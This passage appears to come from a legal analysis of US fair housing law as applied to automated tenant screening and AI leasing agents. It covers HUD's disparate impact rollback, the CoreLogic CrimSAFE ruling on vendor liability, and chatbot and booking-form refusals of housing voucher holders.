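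NCLC replies that the proposal follows from the executive order and not from any change in the law. That is a little too strong, because *Loper Bright* did change how much weight courts must give the regulation. But that isn't a reason for HUD to delete it. A judge who owes the regulation no deference may still find it useful, and a landlord may prefer a published test to piecing one together from court decisions. NFHA's *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), which other civil rights, consumer and housing groups also signed, urged HUD to drop the proposal. In a separate comment, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Impact Fund called the existing standard crucial to equal access to housing and lending.

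HUD also claims that its rules presumed unlawful discrimination from "any variance in outcomes". That claim is hard to reconcile with the regulation, which requires the plaintiff to prove that a practice caused the harm and then allows the defendant to justify the practice. The company in the worked example could still win with a ratio of 0.74.

HUD makes a better argument in its August notice, warning that the threat of liability encourages organizations to count people by race and adjust their decisions until the numbers balance. Kennedy had the same concern in 2015, but he responded by limiting disparate impact claims rather than abolishing them. The risk also depends on the remedy. A landlord who replaces a credit score with a bank statement check applies the same rule to everyone, but one who sets a lower cutoff for Black applicants commits disparate treatment.

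Most of the legal argument in the August notice doesn't apply to the Fair Housing Act. HUD relies on *Alexander v. Sandoval*, a 2001 Supreme Court decision that treated Title VI as a ban on intentional discrimination only. In 2015, the Court held that the Fair Housing Act isn't limited to intentional discrimination. HUD also objects to burdensome litigation and compliance costs but doesn't estimate them. It counted 500 active and 585 closed Title VI investigations and reviews between 2023 and 2025, but doesn't track how many rested on disparate impact alone.

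HUD says deleting the regulation would not affect anyone's rights or obligations, and in January it used this claim to justify allowing 30 days for comments instead of its usual 60. The claim may be strictly correct, since the act and the 2015 decision would remain. In practice, however, courts could differ more on questions such as whether an alternative must be equally effective, which could decide who wins in the worked example.

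### State law

Some states are trying to fill the gap. On September 17, 2026, 14 state attorneys general, including those of California, New York, Illinois and Washington, issued joint guidance declaring that disparate impact protections remain legal and enforceable. In the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, published by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, they argue that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress has passed. NFHA (2026) welcomed the guidance and said it would help people understand their protections. The guidance creates no new rights or obligations, so its main value is as a warning that these 14 offices intend to bring cases that HUD might not.

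New Jersey did not sign the guidance, but it finalized its own disparate impact rules covering housing and employment on December 15, 2025, according to FairPlay AI, which sells fairness testing to lenders. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association, also names Illinois among the states that have preserved or strengthened disparate impact liability in lending, and notes that similar efforts stalled in Delaware. Delaware's attorney general signed the joint guidance anyway, so a state's public position can be stronger than its legislation.

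California law now requires something close to the bank statement check. Since 2024, a landlord there who uses credit history to judge an applicant with a government rent subsidy must first offer the applicant the option of using bank statements, pay records or benefit payments instead to show that they can pay their share. This helps voucher holders while the apartment is still available, and it spares them from having to prove a racial disparity, name the practice that caused it and propose an alternative.

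State agencies get some of their funding from HUD. HUD's 2025 funding conditions purported to stop them from pursuing disparate impact claims even where state law allowed it, according to the states' March 2026 *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, published by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. HUD later confirmed that it would not enforce the conditions or apply them to 2026 funding, and the states agreed to end the lawsuit. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Full Victory in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026) somewhat overstates the outcome, because the states got what they wanted without a court ruling that would stop a future administration from trying again.

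### When there is no fixed rule

Louis could point to a score and a cutoff, but a plaintiff challenging an AI agent's decisions may have nothing so definite. If a plaintiff discovered that an agent like Dwelly's forwarded fewer applications from Black renters, that would be evidence of a disparity. The plaintiff would still have to identify the practice that caused it, and there might be no written rule explaining why the agent passed over any particular person.

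The disparity may also build up over several steps. Suppose an agent answers an enquiry, arranges a viewing, checks documents, ranks applications and recommends a tenant. At each step, 95 percent of white applicants and 90 percent of Black applicants go forward. The ratio at each step is about 0.95, which would probably not alarm anyone. But only 59 percent of Black applicants get through all five steps (0.90⁵), compared with 77 percent of white applicants (0.95⁵). The overall ratio is 0.76, almost as low as the one from the score cutoff.

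A plaintiff would therefore want to challenge the whole process. Employment law has allowed this since 1991 if the parts of an employer's decision process cannot be separated for analysis. The Fair Housing Act has no such provision, although a court could adopt the same rule. The landlord would reply that an agent's steps can be separated because the software could log each one. If the agent kept no logs, the plaintiff would have a good argument for treating the process as a single practice, but less evidence of what the agent did.

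Courts have often been suspicious of claims that challenge discretion, and the Dallas nonprofit lost in 2016 for this reason. In 2011, the Supreme Court rejected a nationwide class action against Walmart because the women suing had not shown that its many managers used their discretion over pay and promotion in a common way. But HUD explained in 2013 that a "practice" could be one that allows discretion or subjective criteria.

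An agent is arguably easier to challenge than a group of managers. Managers at fifty buildings each have their own habits, but an agent used in all fifty may run on one model with the same instructions. A plaintiff could define the practice as using that model, with those instructions, to choose applicants. This seems more like a company-wide policy than the discretion in the Walmart case, even if the agent's answers vary between runs. No court seems to have decided the point yet.

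The landlord might respond that the screening practice kept changing. Vendors replace models and managers edit instructions, so the agent that refused someone in March may no longer be in use in June. Analyzing each version separately also leaves fewer applicants in each group, which makes any disparity harder to distinguish from chance.

Paired tests could provide some of the missing evidence. The regulation covers practices that "predictably" cause harm, so a plaintiff could send the agent many matched applications and show that it treats one group worse. But the plaintiff would need access to the same version of the agent, which the landlord or vendor usually controls. Courts can order a defendant to hand over logs and instructions, but normally only after the plaintiff survives a motion to dismiss. Under the 2015 decision, judges should look for a policy and a causal link early in the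 case, so a plaintiff could lose for lack of evidence that only the defendant has.

A plaintiff could easily suggest an alternative to an agent's setup, such as using ordinary code to apply fixed rules or hiding applicants' messages from the model. If the landlord has saved the applications and the agent's settings, an expert could run the applications through both setups and compare the results. Without those records, nobody could reliably show whether the alternative would have been fairer.

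Some unequal treatment by an agent might count as disparate treatment instead, which HUD still treats as a priority. In its 2024 guidance, HUD said that applying criteria inconsistently across protected classes is intentional discrimination, as when a landlord makes exceptions for white applicants but not for similar Black applicants. An agent that gives white applicants a second chance to send a missing payslip but rejects Black applicants who make the same mistake seems close to that example. HUD also warned that using a stand-in for a protected characteristic as a screening criterion can be illegal even when an automated system makes the decision.

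Intent would be hard to prove, since the landlord may not know about the pattern and it is unclear what it would mean for software to intend anything. It would be much easier to prove if the landlord had seen test results showing the pattern and kept using the agent. This gives careless landlords some reason not to test, although a landlord who never tests is poorly prepared to justify the agent in a disparate impact case.

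## Who is liable when software leads to a refusal

After a plaintiff proves that a screening system discriminates, a court must still decide who is liable. The owner, the property manager, the software vendor and the screening company may all have contributed to a refusal, and each has reason to blame the others. US courts have examined this question most fully in a lawsuit over CrimSAFE, a filter for criminal records. The company that sold CrimSAFE was not held liable because the landlord had kept control of the decision. A vendor whose AI agent sends refusals itself may not be able to rely on that reasoning.

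### The Arroyos' application

In July 2015, an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to walk, talk or care for himself. By April 2016 he was ready to leave a nursing home. His mother and court-appointed conservator, Carmen Arroyo, asked to move with him into a two-bedroom apartment in the Connecticut building where she lived. WinnResidential, which managed the building and more than 120,000 units nationwide, screened him with CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's screening product. The report read "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential refused him on April 26.

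The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania from before the accident. Carmen Arroyo did not know this, because the written notice never reached her and the on-site manager could not see the record. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut found in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2023) that the manager gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note. CoreLogic first asked her for a power of attorney, which her son could no longer grant, and then for a copy of her conservatorship certificate with a visible court seal, which she never sent. She learned of the charge by late December, after the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group, began helping her.

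A Pennsylvania court withdrew the charge after she sent it her son's medical history. WinnResidential admitted him on June 23, 2017, ten days after a hearing at the state's human rights commission. By then he had waited nearly 14 months. The company later paid $50,000 to settle the commission complaint. He still had a home to move into only because his mother was already a tenant and had taken a two-bedroom apartment without him. Ruth would have lost her apartment to another applicant long before then.

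### What CrimSAFE showed the landlord

CoreLogic sorted criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions into 36 categories. For each category, the landlord chose how many years back CrimSAFE would flag felony convictions, other convictions, felony charges and other charges, which made 144 settings in all. The limit was 99 years for convictions and seven for charges.

CoreLogic's CrimSAFE filter helped some applicants. It flagged 6 percent of a pool in which the company's unfiltered product found records for 14 percent.

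By default, CrimSAFE showed staff the full record, but it could be set to show only that it had found one. WinnResidential turned off full access for on-site staff because its executives worried that leasing commissions would influence staff decisions. CoreLogic still relied on the landlord to check the result. Its report instructed the on-site manager to "verify the applicability of these records" and follow the building's screening policies, but she could not see the record. WinnResidential's executives could see it, yet the company told the state commission that it did not know the facts behind such results and trusted its vendor.

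### Why CoreLogic won

After a trial, the trial judge ruled in 2023 that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic, because landlords decided which records mattered and whom to accept. On February 20, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Second Circuit upheld the result in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* but rejected that reasoning, holding that the act excludes no class of defendant. The act forbids refusing to rent, and any action that would "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home, for a prohibited reason. Courts have applied it to insurers, lenders and real estate agents, so it can cover a screening company too.

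However, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant's conduct was the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause direct enough for the law to impose liability. The judges relied on a 2017 Supreme Court case in which Miami blamed banks' discriminatory lending for its lost tax revenue. The Supreme Court held that foreseeability alone was not enough. Under the first-step rule, a defendant is generally liable only for harm that occurs at the first step after its conduct.

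CoreLogic supplied CrimSAFE, but WinnResidential chose the settings, restricted access to the records and refused the application. Orrick's *Second Circuit finds no Fair Housing Act liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the landlord's independent decisions as breaking the chain of causation between CoreLogic's conduct and the refusal.

Carmen Arroyo also relied on the "cat's paw" theory. The Supreme Court applied it in a 2011 employment case, holding that an employer could be liable when a biased supervisor's false complaints led a more senior, unbiased manager to fire someone. The Second Circuit replied that the theory applies when a decision-maker acts as a "mere conduit" for someone else's discriminatory intent. WinnResidential had applied its own screening policies to accurate information, and even if those policies were discriminatory, they did not come from CoreLogic.

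The theory fits disparate impact claims poorly because those claims don't depend on anyone's intent. To use it against a software vendor, a court would have to extend it from cases where someone passes on a person's prejudice to cases where someone passes on a program's unjustified result.

The other claims failed too. The trial judge had awarded $1,000 plus punitive damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act because CoreLogic had demanded a power of attorney that Mikhail Arroyo could not give. The appeals court reversed the award because his mother never sent a valid certificate, even after CoreLogic explained what it needed. The claim that the company's document rules harmed disabled people failed partly because no other conservator had ever asked CoreLogic for a file.

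The ruling on causation has limited reach. The appeals judges treated proximate cause as a question of fact and could overturn the trial judge's finding only for a clear mistake. Another trial judge, hearing evidence about a product that gives landlords less control, could reasonably decide the other way. The decision binds federal trial courts only in Connecticut, New York and Vermont.

### The case for holding the vendor liable

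Carmen Arroyo argued that CoreLogic made housing harder to obtain and could have prevented the harm by limiting landlords' options, for example by no longer flagging charges that had not led to a conviction. The judges answered that federal law allows screening companies to report charges for seven years, and that providing this information does not in itself violate the Fair Housing Act.

The US government agreed with her that the act could apply to CoreLogic. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in November 2023, compared screening to home insurance. Because lenders require insurance, courts have held that an insurer can make a house unavailable by refusing to cover it, even though a lender could waive the requirement. The government argued that renting now often requires a good screening report in the same way, and that CoreLogic's product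 would have little value if it did not influence landlords.

The government wanted the trial judge to consider practical effects, including how often the landlord departed from CrimSAFE's results and how CoreLogic marketed the product. It also pointed to choices that landlords could not change, such as CoreLogic's grouping of certain traffic accidents with vandalism.

In an August 2015 sales document, CoreLogic promised that "an accept/decline leasing decision is delivered to your staff". The trial judge discounted this kind of language as mostly older and inconsistent with newer materials, but the document was only eight months old when WinnResidential refused Mikhail Arroyo. Arroyo's report also included the words "disqualifying records were found" below the more cautious heading. The judge gave more weight to CoreLogic's training, in which it told landlords to apply their own policies,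 and to the landlord's power to change the settings.

The insurance comparison is less convincing because an insurer applies its own rules and refuses to sell its own product, while CoreLogic mostly applied rules that WinnResidential had chosen. It works better for a company that sells a score based on its own formula. A landlord can choose the cutoff for such a score without knowing what the score measures.

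How often landlords follow the software can't alone show whether they are deferring to the vendor. A landlord may accept every result because the software is correctly applying the landlord's own rule. Since the government filed its brief, HUD has stopped giving priority to disparate impact cases, so future plaintiffs may not get the same support.

### Who can bring the case

The Arroyos are Latino, so the claim that CrimSAFE harmed Black applicants depended on the Connecticut Fair Housing Center. The Second Circuit ruled that the group lacked standing (the right to bring a case in federal court) because CoreLogic had not directly injured it.

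For decades, fair housing groups relied on a 1982 Supreme Court case, *Havens Realty v. Coleman*, to sue over discrimination. In that case, an apartment owner had given a housing group false information, which interfered with the counseling and referrals it offered renters. Lower courts later read the case to allow a group to sue whenever it had to divert resources to fight discrimination. In 2024, the Supreme Court rejected that reading in a case about an abortion drug. It held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to investigate and oppose a defendant's actions.

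The Connecticut group had spent money investigating CoreLogic, helping applicants and changing its training, but that was no longer enough to give it standing to sue. Five months after the oral argument, the group asked to withdraw its claims, but the judges refused and ruled against it. No court decided whether CrimSAFE disproportionately harmed Black applicants.

This could matter more for future cases than the ruling on causation, because applicants rarely know enough to sue, or even which company screened them. Advocacy groups can still represent individual applicants, and can sue when a company directly disrupts their services, such as counseling. In *Havens*, the Supreme Court also allowed a Black tester to sue because the owner had falsely told her that no apartments were available. A tester might be able to sue on the same basis if an AI agent gives false information about a vacancy,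 but not over a scoring tool, which does not communicate with testers.

### The landlord's five decisions

The Second Circuit listed five matters that WinnResidential controlled: how to configure CrimSAFE, who could see the full records, what the messages said, whether to investigate further or send a refusal letter, and whether to accept the applicant. The table applies this list to three kinds of software to analyze how the court's reasoning might extend to them, since no court seems to have ruled on an AI agent that refuses rental applicants on its own.

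| Matter | Scoring tool | Agent that needs approval | Agent that acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Landlord sets the rules or cutoff; vendor may design the score | Landlord sets the rules; agent uses judgment where they are unclear | Same, but nobody checks that judgment first |
| Access to records | Landlord decides which staff see them | Landlord decides, but staff may read only the agent's summary | Staff may have access but no reason to look |
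| Message wording | Landlord writes it or accepts a template | Agent drafts it; staff can edit | Agent writes and sends it |
| Follow-up | Staff decide whether to investigate | Agent suggests a step; staff decide | Agent decides |
| Final decision | Landlord | Landlord, by approving | Landlord on paper, agent in practice |

A scoring tool that only applies the landlord's rules resembles CrimSAFE, and its vendor would probably win for the same reasons. A vendor that designs the score has a weaker defense because the landlord controls less of the configuration, but the other four matters would still favor the vendor.

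An agent that needs approval also leaves the final decision with a person, but how the vendor presents the file could affect its liability. It helped CoreLogic that CrimSAFE showed full records by default and that WinnResidential chose to hide them. If Ruth's manager saw only "income below requirement, no co-signer" and an approve button, and the vendor had made that the default, the vendor would find it harder to argue that the manager exercised independent judgment.

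Landlords could set CrimSAFE to email refusal letters automatically after a delay, during which they could cancel the letter. WinnResidential used this feature for a time, though not at the Arroyos' building. The trial judge reasoned that the delay gave landlords a chance to assess the applicant. By that reasoning, an agent that refuses applicants unless somebody objects within an hour could count as supervised even if nobody ever reviews its decisions. The appeals court did not address this reasoning, and a chance to cancel seems a weak basis for treating the refusal as the landlord's independent decision.

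When an agent acts alone, no person makes a decision between the software's assessment and the refusal, so the applicant has a much better argument that the harm occurred at the assessment. The vendor could reply that the landlord chose to turn the agent on and gave it the rules. If the landlord set the agent to reject everyone with an eviction filing, that rule caused Ruth's rejection, and the vendor might still escape liability. But if the agent rejected her because its model rated her a poor prospect, the vendor could not point to any rule the landlord had set.

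The vendor's liability may therefore depend more on who supplied the reason for refusal than on who sent the message. An automatic refusal by Findigs resembles the CoreLogic case if it is based on a customer's minimum income, but not if it is based on Findigs' own risk tiers. A company that only supplied the underlying language model would be harder to hold liable, because its model would contribute to the refusal only through the vendor's own choices.

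Under the ruling, vendors can also protect themselves easily by offering many settings and reminding landlords to review each case, whether or not landlords use the settings or do the reviews. WinnResidential chose to withhold records from its on-site staff, which made a careful review less likely but helped CoreLogic's defense because the landlord had made that choice.

### The landlord's own liability

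An applicant usually has a simpler case against the landlord than against the software company, because a landlord can't avoid the Fair Housing Act by letting software make the decision. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf and under their control. The standard US summary of agency law treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. An AI agent is therefore not a legal agent, and a landlord who uses one to refuse applicants is probably directly responsible, as if the landlord had sent the refusal letter.

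The property manager is a legal agent, and the vendor may be one too. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), the Supreme Court held that ordinary rules of vicarious liability apply under the Fair Housing Act, so an employer or other principal is liable for what its employees and agents do within their role, even if the principal did nothing wrong. In that case, a real estate company's salesman had allegedly discriminated against a couple. The company could be liable for his conduct, but its owner was not personally liable just because he owned and ran it.

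HUD's rule on vicarious liability follows the same principle and applies whether or not the principal knew about the discrimination. A landlord can also be directly liable if it knew or should have known about an agent's discrimination and failed to stop it. In *Operational Agency*, a law article about responsibility for AI, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) read the rule as covering decisions landlords make through third-party tools.

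Suppose Ruth's manager uses software that unlawfully discriminates against families with children. The owner could be liable even if they had never heard of the software. If the owner holds the three units through a company, the company would normally be liable, and the owner would be personally liable only with some further involvement.

Vendors try to limit their liability through contracts. CoreLogic and WinnResidential agreed that the landlord was solely responsible for using consumer reports lawfully and that CoreLogic was not the landlord's agent. The trial judge found no agency relationship between CoreLogic and its customers. Such terms can affect which company pays, but they can't take away an applicant's rights, because the applicant never agreed to them. A label in a contract also doesn't settle whether one company is another's agent, because that depends on how they actually work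 together.

Some attempts to shift responsibility to the landlord may help establish that the vendor is the landlord's agent. Findigs handles refusal notices and appeals at the landlord's direction, which is close to the legal definition of an agent. The landlord could therefore be liable for what Findigs does, and Findigs could still be liable for its own discrimination. A large landlord might have the bargaining power to make the vendor share the cost, but an owner with three units probably has to accept the standard terms and has no practical way to test the software.

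### SafeRent and Workday

The 2023 SafeRent ruling, which let the voucher holders' discrimination claims continue, seems to conflict with the CoreLogic decision. The Massachusetts judge reasoned that a landlord cannot "use an intermediary to take discriminatory and prohibited actions on its behalf". Mukherjee and Chang trace those words to a 2019 ruling in the CoreLogic case, made four years before CoreLogic won at trial. The companies are also connected, since CoreLogic was already selling its screening under the SafeRent name when it screened Mikhail Arroyo.

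The two outcomes can be reconciled. Both courts accepted that the Fair Housing Act can apply to a screening company, but the SafeRent judge ruled before hearing any evidence, while CoreLogic won after a trial. The products also differed in that SafeRent's formula produced the score, whereas CrimSAFE filtered records by the landlord's settings. Even so, SafeRent might have won at trial by showing that its customers chose the cutoff and made the final decision.

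In the SafeRent case, the judge refused to dismiss the claims against the management company. Mukherjee and Chang also use this to show that landlords remain liable, but by their own description, that part of the ruling concerned whether Mary Louis had standing to sue. It kept the landlord in the case without deciding whether the landlord was liable for the score.

*Mobley v. Workday* raises a similar question about hiring. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to screen job applicants, for race, age and disability discrimination. Workday argued that employment discrimination law did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. In July 2024, a federal judge in California rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but let the disparate impact claims continue on the theory that it was the employers' agent. The judge found it plausible that employers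 had delegated part of their traditional hiring role to software that recommended some candidates and rejected others.

In May 2025, the judge preliminarily allowed applicants to pursue the age claims together, and in August ordered Workday to produce a list of employers that had used certain of its AI features. None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminated.

The case helps housing applicants less directly than it seems to. Employment statutes list who can be liable, so Mobley needed the agency theory to argue that they covered Workday. The Fair Housing Act has no such list, and the Second Circuit has accepted that the Act can apply to vendors. A rental applicant still has to prove proximate cause. The idea of delegation could help with this, because a landlord who leaves refusals to a vendor's software makes fewer decisions of its own between the vendor's conduct and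 the harm.

### The "operational agency" proposal

Mukherjee and Chang propose a method for tracing responsibility when software acts with some independence. They reject making AI a legal person, partly because people could use it to shield themselves from blame. Instead, they would have courts examine three features of the software as evidence about the people behind it:

- The goals its makers gave it are evidence of what they intended.
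- Its ability to predict outcomes, including any risk warnings in its logs, is evidence of what they could have foreseen.
- Its safeguards are evidence of whether they took reasonable care.

The court would then draw a diagram with a point for each person, company and AI system, joined by arrows for actions such as designing the software or giving it instructions. Each arrow gets a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light, based on the three features. An AI system can appear in the diagram but can't be liable, so the analysis has to lead back to a person or company.

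In Ruth's case, one arrow would run from the vendor to the AI agent, for its design, and another from the property manager, for the instructions. The vendor's arrow would be heavy if its own tests had shown that the agent misread payslips from people paid every two weeks. The manager's arrow would be heavier if the manager had turned off a warning about unusual pay periods. This suggests that Ruth's lawyer should request the test results, instructions, permissions, logs and the screen that the manager saw.

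The CoreLogic case exposes a gap in the proposal. On April 4, 2016, HUD warned landlords that they could not justify excluding people because of arrests alone. CoreLogic emailed its customers about the warning on April 15, 11 days before WinnResidential refused Mikhail Arroyo over a charge. Under the proposal, CoreLogic's knowledge of the risk would count against it, while the email and the company's training would count as evidence of care. But in the Second Circuit's view, foreseeing a harm does not by itself make a company its proximate cause. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that their method does not cover factual causation or damages. Their housing example cites the 2019 CoreLogic ruling instead of the appeal, which was decided 12 days before the date on their article.

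The method also focuses on fault, which disparate impact claims don't require. Its third feature, whether a safer design was available, is the most relevant to housing because it resembles the question of whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. Mukherjee and Chang treat SafeRent's settlement as strong evidence that such an alternative existed, but the settlement didn't resolve that question, and US evidence rules restrict the use of settlements to prove that a disputed claim was valid.

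There is also no formula for the weights. Two experts could agree on every fact about Ruth's application and still disagree about whether the vendor's arrow was heavy or moderate. A judge would have to decide, using the same kind of judgment courts already use to divide blame.

A perfect diagram might prove that the vendor's careless design made the agent understate Ruth's income and that she lost the apartment as a result. To have a claim under the Fair Housing Act, she would still have to show that the mistake involved discrimination, for example because it disproportionately affected a protected class without a good reason. If the agent misread everyone's biweekly payslips and no protected class suffered more than others, neither the vendor nor the landlord would have violated the act.

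## Refusals before an application is made

Ruth applied, so there is a file that a lawyer could use to trace who decided what. Other renters lose the apartment before they can apply. A chatbot replies that the building doesn't take housing vouchers, a booking form doesn't offer a viewing, or nobody answers a message. The best-documented cases concern vouchers, and in two of them software allegedly delivered the refusal.

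Renters turned away before they apply usually get no adverse action notice, because nobody has ordered a report on them. They don't appear in the landlord's approval figures either. Suppose 100 voucher holders and 100 other renters ask about a building, and its chatbot turns away 90 of the voucher holders. Everyone else applies, and the landlord approves 7 of the 10 voucher holders and 70 of the 100 other renters. Both groups of applicants have an approval rate of 70 percent, so a statistical test of the screening score would show no disparity. But only 7 percent of the voucher holders who asked about the building were approved, compared with 70 percent of the other renters.

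### Where landlords may refuse vouchers

Some states and cities have source-of-income laws, which forbid landlords to turn people away because of how they lawfully pay the rent, including with a voucher. Hawaii's law, which took effect in 2023, also forbids landlords to advertise that they don't accept vouchers or to set special terms for people who use them (Civil Beat, 2026). In Massachusetts, landlords also can't refuse someone because of a subsidy program's requirements, according to guidance from the state's Attorney General.

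Elsewhere, a voucher holder has to connect the refusal to a characteristic that federal law protects, usually race. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Housing Discrimination Complaint* (2024) against Tenant Turner, which sells software for booking viewings, Black households make up 20 percent of renters nationally but 48 percent of voucher holders. The complaint's figures for Memphis imply that about 7.1 percent of Black renter households had vouchers in 2021, compared with 0.25 percent of white ones, so refusing vouchers excluded Black renters at about 29 times the rate for white renters. The complaint gives a higher ratio, 96, because it compares the numbers of Black and white voucher holders without adjusting for Memphis having more Black renters.

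Even a gap that large doesn't guarantee a win in court. The Dallas nonprofit sued over refused vouchers and lost. Under a source-of-income law, a recording of the refusal may be enough to win.

Landlords are challenging some of these laws. City Limits' *Landlords Aim To Further Dent Protections for Housing Voucher Holders* (2026) reports that New York City landlords are contesting the city's rules after a state court held a Section 8 requirement unconstitutional. (Section 8 is the older name for the main federal voucher program.) In August 2026, the Illinois Attorney General opposed a landlord's attempt to narrow that state's ban (*Attorney General Raoul, Department of Human Rights Urge Illinois Appellate Court*, 2026). A leasing chatbot that covers several states therefore needs answers that vary by address, and someone has to update them as the laws change.

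### Harbor Group's leasing chatbot

Elizabeth Richardson, a Black voucher holder, wanted to rent at Northgate Crossing, an apartment complex near Chicago managed by Harbor Group. The AI leasing agent on the company's website told her that it would not accept her voucher. She complained to Open Communities, a local fair housing group, which investigated for more than six months. In September 2023, she and Open Communities sued Harbor Group and PERQ, the vendor that supplied the AI agent, in federal court.

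According to Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023), the companies used "preprogrammed" conversational AI to detect voucher holders and tell them about a blanket ban. WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* reports more than 100 such replies. Open Communities (2024) describes an investigation of replies at more than 100 properties, so the two figures may not count the same thing.

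The word "preprogrammed" suggests someone wrote the refusal in advance, not that a language model misread the landlord's policy or made one up. The case is probably the closest public example of an AI leasing agent refusing renters, but it is mainly evidence that software can carry out an unlawful instruction efficiently.

Illinois already banned discrimination by source of income, but the federal lawsuit was based on racial discrimination. Open Communities pointed out that Black renters make up 78 percent of voucher holders in Illinois and 85 percent in the Chicago area. It also cited research finding that voucher refusals disproportionately affect disabled renters, which could support a similar claim based on disability.

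The parties settled in January 2024, four months after the lawsuit began. Evanston Now sets out the main terms of the consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce:

- Harbor Group would not refuse voucher holders solely because of their source of income.
- For two years, it would report its voucher applications and denials in eight states to Open Communities.
- PERQ would not supply automated replies that "violate the FHA" by automatically denying housing to voucher holders.
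- Open Communities would help both companies write suitable replies about vouchers and would provide a training video.

The companies admitted no wrongdoing and the payment is confidential. No court decided whether the chatbot's replies were illegal, although later articles sometimes describe the allegations as findings.

PERQ's promise may not cover voucher refusals in states without a source-of-income law, because the company could argue that those refusals don't violate the Fair Housing Act. Harbor Group's reports are more useful, because they could show whether staff had started rejecting the voucher holders whom the chatbot no longer turned away. But they wouldn't include anyone who didn't apply because of a discouraging reply. The two years should have ended in early 2026, and neither side seems to have published the results.

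### Tenant Turner's blocked viewings

An online form can also refuse renters automatically, without a chatbot. In 2018, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued a property company called Evolve over a form that allegedly denied a viewing to anyone who planned to pay with a voucher (announcement reprinted in PoPville, 2018).

Tenant Turner sold a similar feature to landlords across the country. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, a property manager chose questions from a list, and the software scored each renter's answers from 1 to 10. Renters who scored 6 or more could book a viewing, and the rest learned that they didn't qualify. The manager could also block all enquiries from voucher holders.

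Massachusetts acted first. In 2022, Tenant Turner and its partner Buildium agreed to pay the state $100,000 and remove the feature there (Rios, 2022, *Tenant screening software firms fined $100K for discriminating against Section 8 recipients*). The companies had marketed their screening as "fair housing-compliant".

Fair housing groups kept testing Tenant Turner in other places. On December 21, 2021, a tester with a voucher tried to book a viewing of a house in Charlotte, North Carolina. The screen displayed "Sorry" and a message that the property was not available to tenants with a housing voucher. The same day, a tester who reported income from a job asked about the same house and received an email inviting him to schedule a viewing.

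The groups ran more than 50 tests in 12 places, starting in late 2021. In 45 tests, a tester with a voucher could not book a viewing, and in 44 of those the tester saw a "Sorry" screen. The tests show that the software enforced listings' restrictions on vouchers, even against testers who met the listed income requirement. The groups deliberately picked listings that ruled out vouchers, so the results don't measure how common such refusals were.

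The National Fair Housing Alliance also analyzed every listing on the site in five different months between August 2022 and March 2023. It found more than 4,005 that excluded voucher holders, though it may have counted listings more than once if they stayed up for several months. Some of these listings were in 54 cities and counties with source-of-income laws.

In May 2024, the National Fair Housing Alliance and two Pennsylvania groups filed a HUD complaint against Tenant Turner, which they settled in July 2026. According to the alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement to Strengthen Fair Housing* (2026), the company had already removed the voucher filter voluntarily. It admitted no liability but agreed to pay the groups $85,000, train its staff, and make new advertisers certify that they comply with fair housing law.

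Tenant Turner says voucher holders could always contact landlords directly to arrange a viewing. This may be true, but other renters could book online immediately, and someone who reads that a property is "not available" to them has little reason to phone.

### The calls to Greystar

In July 2026, the nonprofit Housing Rights Initiative filed complaints against Greystar, the largest apartment manager in the United States, with seven civil rights agencies and attorneys general. It alleged 114 violations of source-of-income laws in six states and Washington, D.C.

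Cohen Milstein's *More Than 100 Civil Rights Violations Filed in Multi-State Enforcement Action* (2026), a press release from the group's law firm, describes the tests. From October 2025, testers posed as renters, phoned Greystar buildings, and recorded the calls. They first confirmed that an apartment was available and learned what it cost, then asked whether they could pay with a voucher. If the agent said no, the tester often asked again to rule out a misunderstanding. At one building in Virginia, two testers called on the same day and both heard that it took no vouchers of any type.

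Other agents set conditions that voucher holders could hardly ever meet. In Jersey City, an agent told a tester asking about a $3,125 studio that he needed an income of three times the rent, or $9,375 a month. Voucher holders usually pay about 30 percent of their income toward rent, so someone who earns $2,000 a month would pay about $600. That tenant would fail the agent's test but would pass if the landlord required three times the tenant's share, or $1,800. Anyone who pays exactly 30 percent of their income would also pass, because they earn about 3.3 times their share. A vendor could exclude nearly every voucher holder by applying the formula to the full rent instead of the tenant's share.

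The public record doesn't show that any of the 114 refusals came from an automated system. The press release and news reports refer to "Greystar agents". Some details suggest that these agents were people, such as the one in Jersey City who put the tester on hold, but AI phone agents can sound much like people. Without better evidence, these complaints can't support a claim of AI discrimination.

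They don't give a refusal rate either. The group's lawyer told Civil Beat that the complaints include only unambiguous refusals, and the press release doesn't give the total number of calls. In an earlier Illinois investigation, the group messaged hundreds of brokers and landlords and reported discrimination about 36 percent of the time, according to The Real Deal (2025). That figure leaves out conversations too unclear to judge, but it suggests that refusing vouchers was common without AI.

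Greystar responded that its employees are trained and expected to follow the law. Cohen Milstein's *Greystar Multi-State Housing Discrimination Action* lists the case as current. The possible fines may not worry a company that manages more than 1.1 million units. Hawaii's fines are $2,000 for a first offense and $2,500 for each later one, so the five violations alleged there would cost Greystar about $12,000.

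### Unanswered messages and disability requests

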